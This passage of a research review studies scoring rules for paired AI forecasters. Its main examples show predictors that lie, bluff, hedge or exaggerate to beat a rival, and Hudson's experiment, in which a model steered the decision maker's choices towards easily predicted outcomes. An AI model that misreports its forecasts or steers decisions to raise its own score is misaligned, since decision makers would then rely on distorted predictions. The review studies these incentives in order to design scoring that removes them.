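Other researchers who study several predictive models affecting the same people mostly ask whether the models stabilize. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes three settings, using banks as the example. In the first, the banks compete for the same customers. In the second, each bank has its own customers, who also react to the other banks' models. In the third, each bank's model affects only its own customers, but the banks want to agree on a common model. The paper distinguishes these settings by whose data each model affects, regardless of accuracy. Depending on the conditions, repeated retraining can lead to a stable result or to chaos.

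Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, measure how far a change in one model can shift the best version of another. They find that when two models affect each other's data but not their own, retraining is guaranteed to stabilize if the product of the two effects is below 1. Effects of 0.5 and 1.5, for example, meet this condition because their product is 0.75. Each model is trained to reduce its own loss, so it doesn't benefit directly from another model's mistakes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also studies stability when each model has its own loss, with competing navigation apps as one example.

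Some of this research considers private information, but for other purposes. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) assumes that competitors collect their data independently and don't share it, and uses this to work out how precise their estimates will be. It doesn't treat the unshared data as a strategic advantage. Fybish and Susnjak mention a study in which competitors keep some information private, but that study is about stability. They also list Hudson's zero-sum scoring as a possible remedy for dishonest reporting by competing models, but don't mention that his proof requires the predictors to have equal knowledge.

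## Can repeated exchange of forecasts remove the advantage?

If both predictors forecast in several rounds and see each other's reports, the weaker one could learn from the stronger one, and the score gap might close before the decision maker acts. Hudson conjectured that, when predictors share a prior and have private signals, some joint scoring rule and decision rule would make their repeated public forecasts converge to the pooled belief. This is what they would believe if they combined all their evidence.

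Hudson has not proved the conjecture. The difficulty, he says, is that a predictor might lie early on to mislead its rival into a larger error later. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.5, and the weaker predictor would forecast 0.4 on its own. The stronger predictor then gains 0.01 by being honest. But suppose the weaker predictor adopts whatever its rival reports in the first round, and only the second round counts. The stronger predictor can then report zero in the first round and 0.5 in the second, and gain 0.25, which is 25 times as much.

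### What honest exchange can achieve

The conjecture draws on a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) states it for two rational agents with the same prior, whose probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

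*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed how two such agents can reach agreement. They take turns announcing their probabilities, and each treats the other's announcement as evidence about what the other has seen. If each has only finitely many possible observations, they eventually agree. But for any number n, there is an example in which they repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n.

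In the earlier example with two private signals, honest first-round reports of 2/3 or 1/3 reveal both signals. In the second round, both predictors report the pooled belief of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and the decision maker can choose correctly every time.

Agents can agree without having pooled their evidence. A forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* gives an example with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private. Whatever they roll, each assigns a probability of 1/6 to the two numbers matching. They agree from the start and learn nothing by announcing their probabilities, although telling each other their numbers would settle the question.

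Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. With probability 1, the exchange leads to the pooled belief in one step. The review illustrates this with slightly unfair dice, whose faces come up between 16.4% and 17.0% of the time. Each number gives a different probability of a match, so announcing the probability reveals the number. But this works only if the announcements are precise. If they were rounded to the nearest percentage point, almost all would be 17%, and a listener would learn very little.

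#### Not knowing what the other might have seen

To learn from a rival's forecast, a predictor must work out what evidence could have produced it. In another of the review's examples, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. If both see heads, each is 90% sure that the coin favours heads. After Abigail announces this, Benjamin moves to about 94%, because she may have seen the other flip. If they told each other which flip they had seen, they would both be 90% sure if it was the same flip and about 99% sure if it was not.

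*Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) shows that the result can be much worse if experts don't know how each other's evidence is structured. In its example, a hypothesis and two alternatives each start with a probability of 1/3. One expert has ruled out the first alternative and another has ruled out the second, so together they could prove the hypothesis. Each initially reports 1/2. If they believe their evidence doesn't overlap, they move to 1 in the next round. If they wrongly believe it all comes from the same source, they stay at 1/2. If they consider every degree of overlap equally likely, they settle at about 0.69.

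The theorems also assume a common prior, but a predictor with a bad model of the world may not share its rival's prior. The predictor that gives a user no chance of enjoying *Pulp Fiction* is an extreme case. No evidence can raise a Bayesian's probability from zero, so honest reports from its rival would never correct the error.

### Why traders in a market reveal what they know

The agents in these theorems report honestly. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) studied traders who pursue profit instead. One of his two models uses Robin Hanson's market scoring rule. As in the decision markets described earlier, traders take turns revising a public forecast, and each earns the change they make to the forecast's score. An uninformed organiser publishes the first forecast, and the traders can revise it without limit before the outcome is revealed.

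Ostrovsky proved that if the asset being forecast is separable, the forecast converges to the pooled belief in every equilibrium. An asset is separable if there is no prior under which all traders are certain to hold the same estimate, whatever each has seen, even though their pooled evidence could give a different one. This condition rules out cases like the fair dice. If an asset is not separable, there is a prior and an equilibrium in which the traders' evidence stays unpooled.

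The proof uses a hypothetical outsider who sees only the published forecasts and whose beliefs must eventually settle. If they settle while the asset could still have two different values, separability means that some trader can expect a profit from revising the forecast, and that this profit doesn't shrink towards zero as trading continues. A trader who maximises profit wouldn't keep ignoring it, so the beliefs can settle only on the right value.

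An asset whose value is the sum of the traders' signals is always separable. The two-signal example qualifies because each good signal raises the pooled forecast by 0.3. Every asset is also separable if one trader already knows everything, which is encouraging when one predictor is much stronger.

When an asset isn't separable, asking another question can help. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan describe a political analyst who knows whether winning in Iowa will help or hurt a candidate nationally, and an Iowan who knows whether the candidate will win there. Whatever they know, each gives the candidate an even chance of becoming president, so a market on the presidency alone reveals nothing. If the organiser adds a market on Iowa, the Iowan trades in it, and the analyst can then use its price to forecast the presidency.

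Later work found that the result is fragile. According to Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), small changes in traders' private information can make a separable asset non-separable. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that trading in a separable asset can fail to pool the evidence if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity, and they confirmed this in an experiment. Ostrovsky's theorem also concerns the eventual forecast, and allows traders to hide or misrepresent their evidence along the way.

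### When it pays to wait or bluff

How quickly a trader reveals its evidence depends on how that evidence relates to other traders' evidence. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) analysed two cases under a logarithmic market scoring rule in *Gaming Prediction Markets*.

In the first case, the signals are independent once the truth is known. For example, several customers might buy items from a batch made with either good or poor materials, and each knows only whether their own item broke. Chen and colleagues prove that in the only equilibrium, every trader reveals its evidence immediately. The signals partly repeat each other, so a trader who waits loses some of the value of its evidence to those who trade first.

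In the second case, the signals are independent but jointly influence the outcome, as votes do in an election. Immediate honesty is then not an equilibrium, and no equilibrium reveals all the evidence within a finite number of trades. A trader can gain by waiting, because seeing another trader's evidence makes its own more valuable. A trader can also bluff by moving the forecast the wrong way, then profit when others are misled.

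The quadratic score shows the same difference. Suppose Alice can revise the forecast, then Bob, then Alice again. In the example with two signals, Alice gains about 0.028 on average if she reveals her signal at once, but only 0.022 if she waits and Bob honestly reports what his own signal implies.

Now suppose a machine has two parts, and each is sound with probability 0.5. The machine works with probability 0.9 if both parts are sound, 0.2 if only one is, and 0.1 if neither is. Alice has inspected one part and Bob the other. Alice gains 0.04 on average if she reveals her finding immediately, but 0.0625 if she waits until Bob has revealed his. Economists call signals substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, as with the product, and complements if having one makes the other more valuable, as with the machine.

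Chen and colleagues suggest paying less for later revisions. With this discounting, the forecast approaches the pooled belief exponentially in every equilibrium, even when signals are independent.

### Zero-sum scores give less reason to share

Someone has to subsidize these markets. The payments for successive revisions add up to the final forecast's score minus the initial one's, so the traders jointly earn money by improving the forecast. Without a subsidy, one trader's gain is another's loss, and Chen and colleagues cite a classic result that rational, risk-neutral traders with a common prior will not trade at all in such a market.

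Zero-sum scoring has the same problem. Suppose the decision maker will take action A whatever the predictors report. Both predictors announce forecasts at the same time, then submit final forecasts, and only the final ones are scored. In equilibrium, neither learns anything useful from the other's announcement. Each can ignore it, so the exchange can't increase its own average error. Each can also announce figures at random, with each figure as likely as it would normally be, which gives its rival no information. So the exchange can't reduce the rival's average error either.

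The organiser can make the announcements informative by scoring them too. In the two-signal example, suppose the organiser accepts only 2/3 or 1/3 in the first round. A predictor with a good signal could report 1/3, as if its signal were bad. It would lose (2/3 − 1/3)² ≈ 0.111 on average in that round. In the second round, a rival that believed the lie would be off by 0.3 whichever signal it saw, so the liar would gain 0.09. Lying about a bad signal leads to the same loss and gain.

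If the two rounds count equally, the lie gives no advantage and honest exchange is an equilibrium. Lying does give an advantage if the second round counts more than about 1.23 times as much as the first. Giving early forecasts more weight discourages lying here for much the same reason that discounting does in a market.

### When the reports also decide the action

Ostrovsky's model assumes that chance fixes the asset's value before trading starts, and that everyone eventually learns it regardless of the forecasts and trades. This assumption fails when the forecasts determine which action the decision maker takes. Nobody learns how an untaken action would have turned out, so nobody can profit from correcting an error about it.

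Suppose again that each predictor has a signal about A, that B has a known 0.55 chance of success, and that the organiser scores both rounds, but only if the decision maker takes A. The decision maker applies the optimistic rule to the second-round forecasts. If both predictors are honest, the decision maker takes A only when both signals are good. Both predictors then make the same forecasts and score zero.

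A predictor with a bad signal can do better by lying and reporting 2/3 in the first round. If its rival has a good signal, the rival concludes that both signals are good and reports 0.8 in the second round. The liar knows that the true chance is 0.5 and reports that. The decision maker takes A because of the rival's 0.8 forecast, and the liar gains (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09. If the rival's signal is also bad, the rival's second forecast is 0.5, the decision maker takes B, and the liar loses nothing. The liar gains 0.04 on average.

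Giving the first round more weight no longer helps. The decision maker takes A only if the rival also reported 2/3 in the first round, so both made the same error and their first-round scores cancel. Adding more rounds doesn't help either if the predictors know which round is last. The liar can keep reporting 0.8, as it would if both signals were good, then switch to 0.5 in the last round.

The averaging rule has the same problem, because the mean of 0.8 and 0.5 is 0.65 and the decision maker still takes A. Requiring both final forecasts to be above 0.55 doesn't help either, because the liar can report just over 0.55, as it could with a single round. A rational rival would expect such lies and give less weight to a first-round report of 2/3, so it would also learn less when that report is honest.

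This shows that the most direct approach fails, even for two rational predictors with equally good evidence. It doesn't disprove Hudson's conjecture, which requires only that some scoring rule and decision rule work, and which lets predictors lie along the way if their forecasts eventually converge.

If the exchange were subsidised, as in a market scoring rule, and the final forecast were correct, the traders' combined earnings would equal the initial forecast's squared error on the action taken. As a group, they would therefore prefer whichever action the initial forecast misjudged most. A symmetric scheme of this kind isn't zero-sum, so it would also lose the guarantee of honesty that Hudson proved for predictors with equal knowledge.

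Reading the exchange may not help the decision maker detect bluffing. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that any finite conversation is a rational dialogue in some context, so forecasts that jump around could come from honest predictors with unusual evidence.

### Experiments with cooperating language models

Researchers have tested whether language models forecast better after exchanging evidence, but the models in these experiments were cooperating. None received a reward for being more accurate than the others, so the results don't show whether competitors would share evidence.

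Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, had groups of three models forecast 202 yes/no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and then revise their own forecasts. In groups that combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exchange reduced the logarithmic loss by about 4%, from 0.501 to 0.481, when all three had the same background information. When each had different information, the loss fell by a similar amount, from 0.475 to 0.453, but this could have been due to chance. Groups of three copies of the same model did slightly worse after the exchange, which could also have been due to chance.

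The experiment is a weak test of pooling evidence, because the extra information did not improve the models' forecasts even before any exchange. Schneider and Schramm used a model to condense Metaculus comments into short summaries, which may have removed whatever was useful.

In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.4-mini fuller evidence, with up to 20 documents for each of 250 yes/no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. All three copies saw the half of the documents that best matched the question, and the researchers divided the rest among them. Each copy made a forecast, read the others' arguments and the documents they cited, but not their probabilities, and then forecast again. The system averaged the final forecasts. The researchers repeated the test on 231 questions from another collection, FutureX.

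The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better. It leaves out a final correction for overconfidence, which reduced the errors of the first arrangement to 0.158 and 0.201.

| Arrangement | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence, exchanging arguments | 0.165 | 0.221 |
| Same evidence, exchanging arguments | 0.165 | 0.243 |
| Same evidence, exchanging arguments and probabilities | 0.182 | 0.243 |
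| Always forecasting the overall share of "yes" answers | 0.178 | 0.229 |

Li and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to giving the copies different evidence. The FutureX results support this, but on the Polymarket questions, copies with the same evidence did just as well once they stopped seeing each other's probabilities. When copies shared both evidence and probabilities, their disagreement fell by about three-quarters after one round, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated.

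The exchange itself made little difference. On the Polymarket questions, copies with different evidence had an average error of 0.170 before the exchange, 0.169 if they exchanged only numerical forecasts, and 0.165 if they exchanged arguments and documents. Neither improvement was statistically significant. Hudson's conjecture is about exchanging forecasts, which reduced the error less than exchanging arguments and documents did, even though no model had a reason to lie.

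## What if the reward goes to the winner and not by the margin?

The zero-sum score rewards a predictor by the size of its lead. Forecasting contests and leaderboards often reward only the winner, as do developers choosing between models. The reports that maximize a contestant's chance of winning can differ from those that maximize its expected lead. Honesty can therefore fail even if nobody acts on the forecasts and they don't affect the outcome.

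*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with two forecasters. The first believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, which has a 20% chance by its own estimate. If it instead reports slightly more than 90%, it gets the better score whenever the event happens, which has an 80% chance by its own estimate.

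Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate, reporting probabilities closer to zero or one than their true beliefs. This can make forecasters look overconfident even when their beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A decision maker can correct for the exaggeration after working out how large it is.

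With three contestants, honesty can leave the best forecaster with no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has an even chance of happening. Alice correctly reports 0.5, Bob reports 0.9 and Charlie reports 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice could win half the time by reporting 0 or 1 instead.

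Contestants do behave this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to forecast college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

### One informed contestant

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) studies a contest in which one contestant knows more than the others. Each event is the toss of a biased coin, which is equally likely to favour heads or tails. The less likely side comes up with probability p < 0.5. Only the informed contestant knows which side each coin favours, so the others' honest report is always 0.5. The highest total quadratic score wins, with ties broken at random.

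Suppose two contestants forecast one coin flip, and p is 0.3. If both are honest, the informed contestant wins 70% of the time. But the uninformed one can guess a side and report it as certain. It then beats an honest rival whenever the guess is right, which raises its chance of winning from 30% to 50%.

The informed contestant's best reply is to exaggerate too, by reporting that the favoured side is certain. In equilibrium, both contestants make extreme reports. Half the time the reports match and the two tie. Otherwise, the informed contestant wins if the favoured side comes up. Its chance of winning is therefore

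½ × ½ + ½ × (1 − p) = ¾ − p/2,

and its rival's is ¼ + p/2. With p at 0.3, these are 60% and 40%. If the informed contestant made a less extreme report, it would win only half the time, and if the uninformed one did, it would win only 30% of the time. Neither report reveals that the favoured side has a 70% chance.

More rivals make honesty even less attractive. Against nine uninformed contestants who all guess, an honest informed contestant would win only about 0.2% of the time, because somebody almost always guesses right. If it reported the favoured side as certain, it would win about 14% of the time.

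With two coins and two contestants, the informed one sometimes exaggerates its confidence and sometimes understates it. If p is 0.4, it never reports what it believes. It reports 0.5 for both coins 37.5% of the time, and otherwise reports the favoured side of one coin as certain and gives 0.5 for the other.

### Why a leader hedges

Over many events, an informed contestant can expect to build up a lead, which it then mainly wants to protect. Monroe and colleagues show that it can do this by hedging, which means moving its reports towards its rivals'. Hedging lowers its expected score but makes the score less variable. They compare this to a basketball team that runs down the clock when it is ahead, while the team that is behind attempts more long shots.

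Suppose there are ten coins, p is 0.2, and the only rival always reports 0.5. The table shows what happens if the informed contestant reports the same probability for the less likely side of every coin.

| Report for the less likely side | Most times that side can come up if the contestant is to win | Chance of winning | Expected lead per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exaggerated) | 2 | 68% | 0.05 |
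| 0.2 (honest) | 3 | 88% | 0.09 |
| 0.35 (hedged) | 4 | 97% | 0.0675 |

Hedging cuts the chance of losing from 12% to 3%, but reduces the expected lead by a quarter. A predictor would therefore hedge if rewarded only for winning, but be honest if rewarded by the margin.

Monroe and colleagues prove the general result with geometry. Under the quadratic score, a contestant's total penalty is the squared distance between its reports and the outcomes. With two events, each contestant's reports are a point in a square, and the four possible combinations of outcomes are its corners. With more events, the square becomes a cube or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The contestant whose point is closest to the corner for the actual outcomes wins.

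An honest uninformed contestant's report is at the centre. The honest informed contestant's report is some way towards the corner where every coin lands on its favoured side, and the hedged report is halfway between the two. If few coins land on their less likely side, the outcome is closer to the hedged report than to the centre, so hedging wins. If many do, the outcome is closer to the hedged report than to the honest informed one, so hedging does at least as well as honesty. The hedged report therefore wins whenever the honest informed one would, and in some cases where the honest informed one would lose.

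The theorem also rules out roughly honest equilibria when there are enough events. Monroe and colleagues give an example with at least 32 events and a 90% chance for each favoured side. The informed contestant does better by moving every report from 0.9 to 0.7 than by keeping its reports within about 0.04 of its beliefs.

The theorem's stated condition is much stricter and would need more than a million events to cover this example, but it is sufficient, not necessary. If the rivals are exactly honest, a direct calculation for 32 events also favours hedging. An informed contestant would lose about 800 contests in a million by being honest and 5 or 6 by hedging. The gain is small because the informed contestant nearly always wins anyway, but anyone who relied on its hedged forecasts would be using figures that were off by 0.2.

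This contradicts a common belief that contestants become honest when there are enough events. Monroe and colleagues trace that belief to Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, among others. They don't know what the equilibrium looks like with many events, but in their numerical experiments with many events, they found no form of exaggeration that helped the weaker contestants. They suspect that the best forecaster still usually wins, so the best forecaster could win a contest even if the forecasts it collects are misleading.

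### When two contestants are nearly honest

Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be nearly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's reports and about the outcomes. A contestant's chance of winning barely changes with its total lead when it is far ahead or far behind, but in between it rises in almost a straight line. If a single event can move the lead only along that nearly straight part, each extra point adds about the same amount to the chance of winning. The contestant then does best by maximising its expected score, which means reporting honestly.

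If the straight line has slope β and the true chance of winning is never more than ε away from it, the best report is within √(2ε/β) of the contestant's belief. The full theorem requires the total score difference to have a standard deviation of at least 4 and each contestant's chance of winning to be roughly between 20% and 80%. Under those conditions, this limit on how far the best report can be from the belief shrinks slowly, halving when the number of events increases 16-fold.

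These requirements conflict if one contestant is clearly better. Suppose its average lead is 0.01 per event, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard deviation of its total lead reaches 4 after 400 independent events. By then its expected lead is also 4, so it has about an 84% chance of winning, just outside the range. If its average lead per event were half as large, the chance would be about 69%, well inside the range. The theorem is therefore most useful when the contestants are almost equally good.

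Contestants may also learn from a leaderboard that they are far ahead or far behind, so Monroe and colleagues suggest that organisers reveal less about the standings.

They expect more dishonesty with three or more strong contestants, because each has to beat the best of the others. With many contestants, honesty fails even if everyone knows the same things. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that all the reports are then 0 or 1 in equilibrium. For an event with a 70% chance, seven contestants are enough for this to happen. Five report 1 and two report 0, and none can improve its chance of winning by changing its report. The proportion reporting 1 is close to the true probability, but the winner's report reveals almost nothing about it.

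### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without chance can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Such a contest has only finitely many possible results, but a contestant can report infinitely many probabilities, so some different reports must lead to the same results.

They propose a lottery instead. With two contestants, one event and the quadratic score, the contestant that reports p wins with probability

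½ + ½ × [(w − y)² − (p − y)²],

where w is its rival's report and y is the outcome. The part in square brackets is the zero-sum score, so a contestant maximises its chance of winning by maximising its expected zero-sum score. If the forecasts can't affect the outcome, it does this by being honest, whatever its rival reports. Witkowski and colleagues adapted the idea from the relative scoring in Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004).

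The drawback is that the better forecaster often loses. With one coin, p = 0.2 and a rival who reports 0.5, the informed contestant wins only 54.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other truthful contest with two forecasters and one event gives the better forecaster a higher chance of winning.

With several events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty is still the best strategy if information about one event doesn't change anyone's beliefs about the others. In the coin example, the informed contestant needs about 330 events to have a 95% chance of winning the prize. If the organiser instead added up each contestant's scores and everyone forecast honestly, about 20 events would be enough.

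In their 2021 paper, Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of events the lotteries need to find a near-best forecaster grows in proportion to n log n for n contestants. With honest reports and no lottery, it grows only in proportion to log n. Going from 10 contestants to 100 therefore multiplies the number of events by 20 with the lotteries and by 2 without them. They suggest choosing the winner at random, with odds that rise exponentially with total score. If the odds rise slowly enough, contestants stay close to honest, and the number of events again grows in proportion to log n.

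In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no significant competition that has used either design, and they think organisers dislike the randomness. They propose scoring each contestant against an average of its most accurate peers' forecasts instead of the actual outcome. In data from a 2023 contest with 50 questions, these scores predicted accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores did. But Srinivasan and colleagues have not proved that the method makes contestants honest, and it is no use for a pair of predictors, because each one's only peer is its rival.

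### Rewarding paired predictors

The organiser of a paired forecast can avoid these problems by paying each predictor its zero-sum score for every event, without declaring a winner. If the prize must go to one predictor, the lottery keeps the expected reward in line with the margin.

Rewarding wins would also bring back the preference for predictable outcomes that zero-sum scoring removes, even when both predictors know the same things. Suppose both know that action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.4, and the decision maker uses the averaging rule. If both are honest, the decision maker takes A and each predictor wins half the time. One predictor can instead report zero for A and 0.2 for B. The averages are then 0.25 and 0.30, so the decision maker takes B. B fails 60% of the time, and when it does, the report of 0.2 beats the rival's honest 0.4. The lie therefore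 raises the predictor's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, although its expected zero-sum score falls from zero to −0.04.

Developers can create a winner-take-all contest without intending to if they train predictors on the margin but keep only the one that finishes first. This selection favours any habit that helps a predictor win. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a related problem on a public leaderboard for AI models, where companies can test several versions privately and publish only the best. In one of its simulations, a family of models ranks below another that is weaker on average. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) warns that the winner's curse inflates scores near the top of a leaderboard, and recommends publishing the uncertainty in each model's rank.

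Choosing by total margin instead of the number of wins measures skill better, but a predictor that is trying to be chosen still has an incentive to misreport. The predictor with the highest total still gets the whole prize, as in the contests Monroe and colleagues studied. Frongillo and colleagues' random choice would weaken that incentive, but developers would sometimes have to keep the weaker predictor.

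## How unequal are AI forecasters, and what has been tested?

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks in an artificial decision problem. A decision maker chooses among eight actions, each of which can lead to any of eight outcomes. Eight numbers describe the situation, and a randomly generated network uses them and the chosen action to set the true probabilities of the outcomes. Another network, the predictor, learns to forecast the outcomes.

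The decision maker has randomly generated preferences and chooses by softmax, which favours actions that look better but gives every action some chance. The probability of taking an action with expected value U is proportional to e^U, so the decision maker would choose an action worth 2 over one worth 1 about 73% of the time. With two predictors, the decision maker uses the optimistic rule to value each action.

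The training rewards the logarithmic score and accounts for how changing a forecast would change the decision maker's choice. A model trained this way can easily learn to steer that choice, so the experiment is a hard test of zero-sum scoring.

Hudson compared three arrangements. In the first, the model received an ordinary score. In the second, it received its score minus that of a copy making identical predictions. In the third, two slightly different predictions from the same model competed. Hudson produced the differences with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units for each prediction. He used dropout in the other two arrangements as well, so that dropout alone couldn't explain the results.

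With the ordinary score, the model became the most accurate of the three on the actions the decision maker took, because it steered the choice towards outcomes that were easy to predict. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at which point the decision maker's utility, a measure of how much it likes the outcomes, stopped improving. The steering reinforced itself, because the worse the model's forecast for an action was, the more the model gained by keeping the decision maker away from that action, and the less it then learned about the action.

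Under both zero-sum arrangements, accuracy improved on all actions and utility kept rising. The two performed about equally well, and each had a statistically significant difference from the ordinary score.

Another experiment started with a model that had already learned to steer. Competition with an identical copy removed the steering about as well as training that left out the forecasts' influence on the decision. The dropout pair removed it faster and finished with more accurate forecasts and higher utility. Its advantage was statistically significant over the training that left out influence, but not over competition with an identical copy.

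### Why slight disagreement helped

A predictor's expected zero-sum score is the sum, over all actions, of

(chance that the decision maker takes the action) × (expected lead over the rival on that action).

Changing a forecast can raise this sum by increasing the lead on an action or by making actions with a larger lead more likely. Against an identical copy, the lead is zero on every action, so only accuracy matters. But a model that has learned to understate the value of a good action corrects the mistake slowly, because the decision maker rarely takes that action.

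Dropout breaks the tie by making the two predictions differ. Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.5, and the predictions are 0.08 and 0.12. If the decision maker takes the action, the better prediction's quadratic score is higher by 0.42² − 0.38² = 0.032, so training raises that prediction to make the action more likely to be taken. The worse prediction would do better if the action were less likely to be taken, but the lower forecast has no influence under the optimistic rule. If both predictions are too high, the higher one is worse, and training lowers it. In both cases the higher forecast moves towards the truth, and the correction affects both predictions because they come from one network.

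Hudson suggests much the same explanation, but only as speculation. In the 2024 preprint, he instead guessed that dropout helped because the decision maker took a wider range of actions during training. That guess may be partly right. Under the averaging rule, both forecasts influence the choice and their effects roughly cancel, yet he found no major change when the decision maker used averages. The results also held with the quadratic score, with more than two predictors, and when the decision maker considered only actions of above-median value.

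### What the experiment leaves out

The two dropout predictors disagree, but neither is better on average. Dropout changes their errors at random for every prediction, so neither can learn where the other will be wrong. A stronger predictor's incentive to steer comes from its rival's persistent errors, such as always predicting that a user will hate *Pulp Fiction*.

On the project's Manifund funding page, *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, Hudson wrote that private information made no difference in the toy model, but he gave no figures. The published paper presents the dropout runs as its evidence on predictors with different information. The robustness checks it lists don't include a lasting difference in evidence or skill.

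A small calculation suggests that if the gap lasts, the stronger predictor could gain by misreporting. Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.4 and option B with probability 0.5, and the weaker predictor always reports 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. The decision maker averages the forecasts, multiplies the averages by ten and applies softmax. If the stronger predictor reports the true probabilities, the decision maker chooses A about 8% of the time. The stronger predictor's best reports are about 0.55 for A and 0.47 for B, which raise the chance of choosing A to 16% and its own expected score from 0.007 to 0.011.

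When the decision maker averages the forecasts and chooses by softmax, a stronger predictor gains from at least a slight lie whenever its lead is larger on one action than another. A small change in a forecast shifts the choice probabilities slightly, while the penalty is the square of the error and so is much smaller. If the decision maker always takes the best-looking action, a lie helps only if it is big enough to change the decision.

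### How far apart are current forecasters?

Published accuracy scores are easy to convert into score gaps. If one forecaster's average squared error is 0.01 lower than another's on the same questions, it would earn an average of 0.01 per question under the zero-sum score, because the uncertainty term cancels.

ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. It takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that superforecasters' average squared error was 0.017 lower than that of the best language models, after adjusting for question difficulty. That gap is about as large as the models' improvement over a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October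 2024, had an error of 0.117, and a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later had an error of 0.102. On these figures, a model paired with one a year older might gain about 0.015 per question on average.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had expected models to catch up later, around November 2026. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The comparison relies on extrapolation, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024.

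ForecastBench now reports results on a scale called the Brier Index. Epoch AI explains that 100 is perfect, 50 is an uninformed guess and 0 is as wrong as possible. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives market-question results on both scales. Superforecasters scored 80.3, an average squared error of 0.039, and the best AI system at that time scored 75.8, an error of 0.059. These figures fit the formula

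index = 100 × (1 − √(average squared error)).

The gap was therefore 0.020, according to a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reported closer overall scores, 69.3 for superforecasters and 67.7 for Lightning Rod's own Foresight-v3. By the same formula, these scores correspond to errors of about 0.094 and 0.104, a gap of 0.010.

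Tournaments on Metaculus show the same convergence. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. These points come from a logarithmic score, so they don't convert directly into squared error.

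Large gaps remain further down the rankings. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament trailed the professionals by 12 points. *The copier line*, an analysis of 527 ForecastBench entries, found that 442 did significantly worse on market questions than a forecaster who repeated the market price.

### Why the average says little about the worst action

If the stronger predictor is always right, an average gap of 0.01 in squared error could mean that the weaker one is off by 0.1 on every action. It could also mean that the weaker one is right about 24 actions out of 25 and off by 0.5 on the other. The stronger predictor would then gain 0.25, or 25 times the average, by getting that one action chosen.

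Even without such an extreme pattern, a long list of actions gives the stronger predictor a lot to choose from. Suppose the weaker predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the average gap is again 0.01. Among 100 actions, its largest error will typically be about 0.27, so the gap on that action will be about 0.07.

A predictor that steers the decision looks for questions where one particular forecaster is wrong, and a benchmark doesn't choose its questions that way. The limit on the decision maker's loss under the optimistic rule also depends on the weaker predictor's errors on the two actions involved, and either error can be large even when that predictor's average score is good.

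Metaculus found that professionals beat the bot team on 64% of questions in its spring 2026 tournament, but the average difference was only 1.25 points because many of the bots' wins were larger. The difference also varied by question type, with the bots 3.5 points ahead on questions with numerical answers, 2.5 behind on yes/no questions and 5 behind on multiple-choice ones. The samples were small, especially for multiple-choice questions, but a predictor could easily learn a difference of this kind.

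### Do models make the same mistakes?

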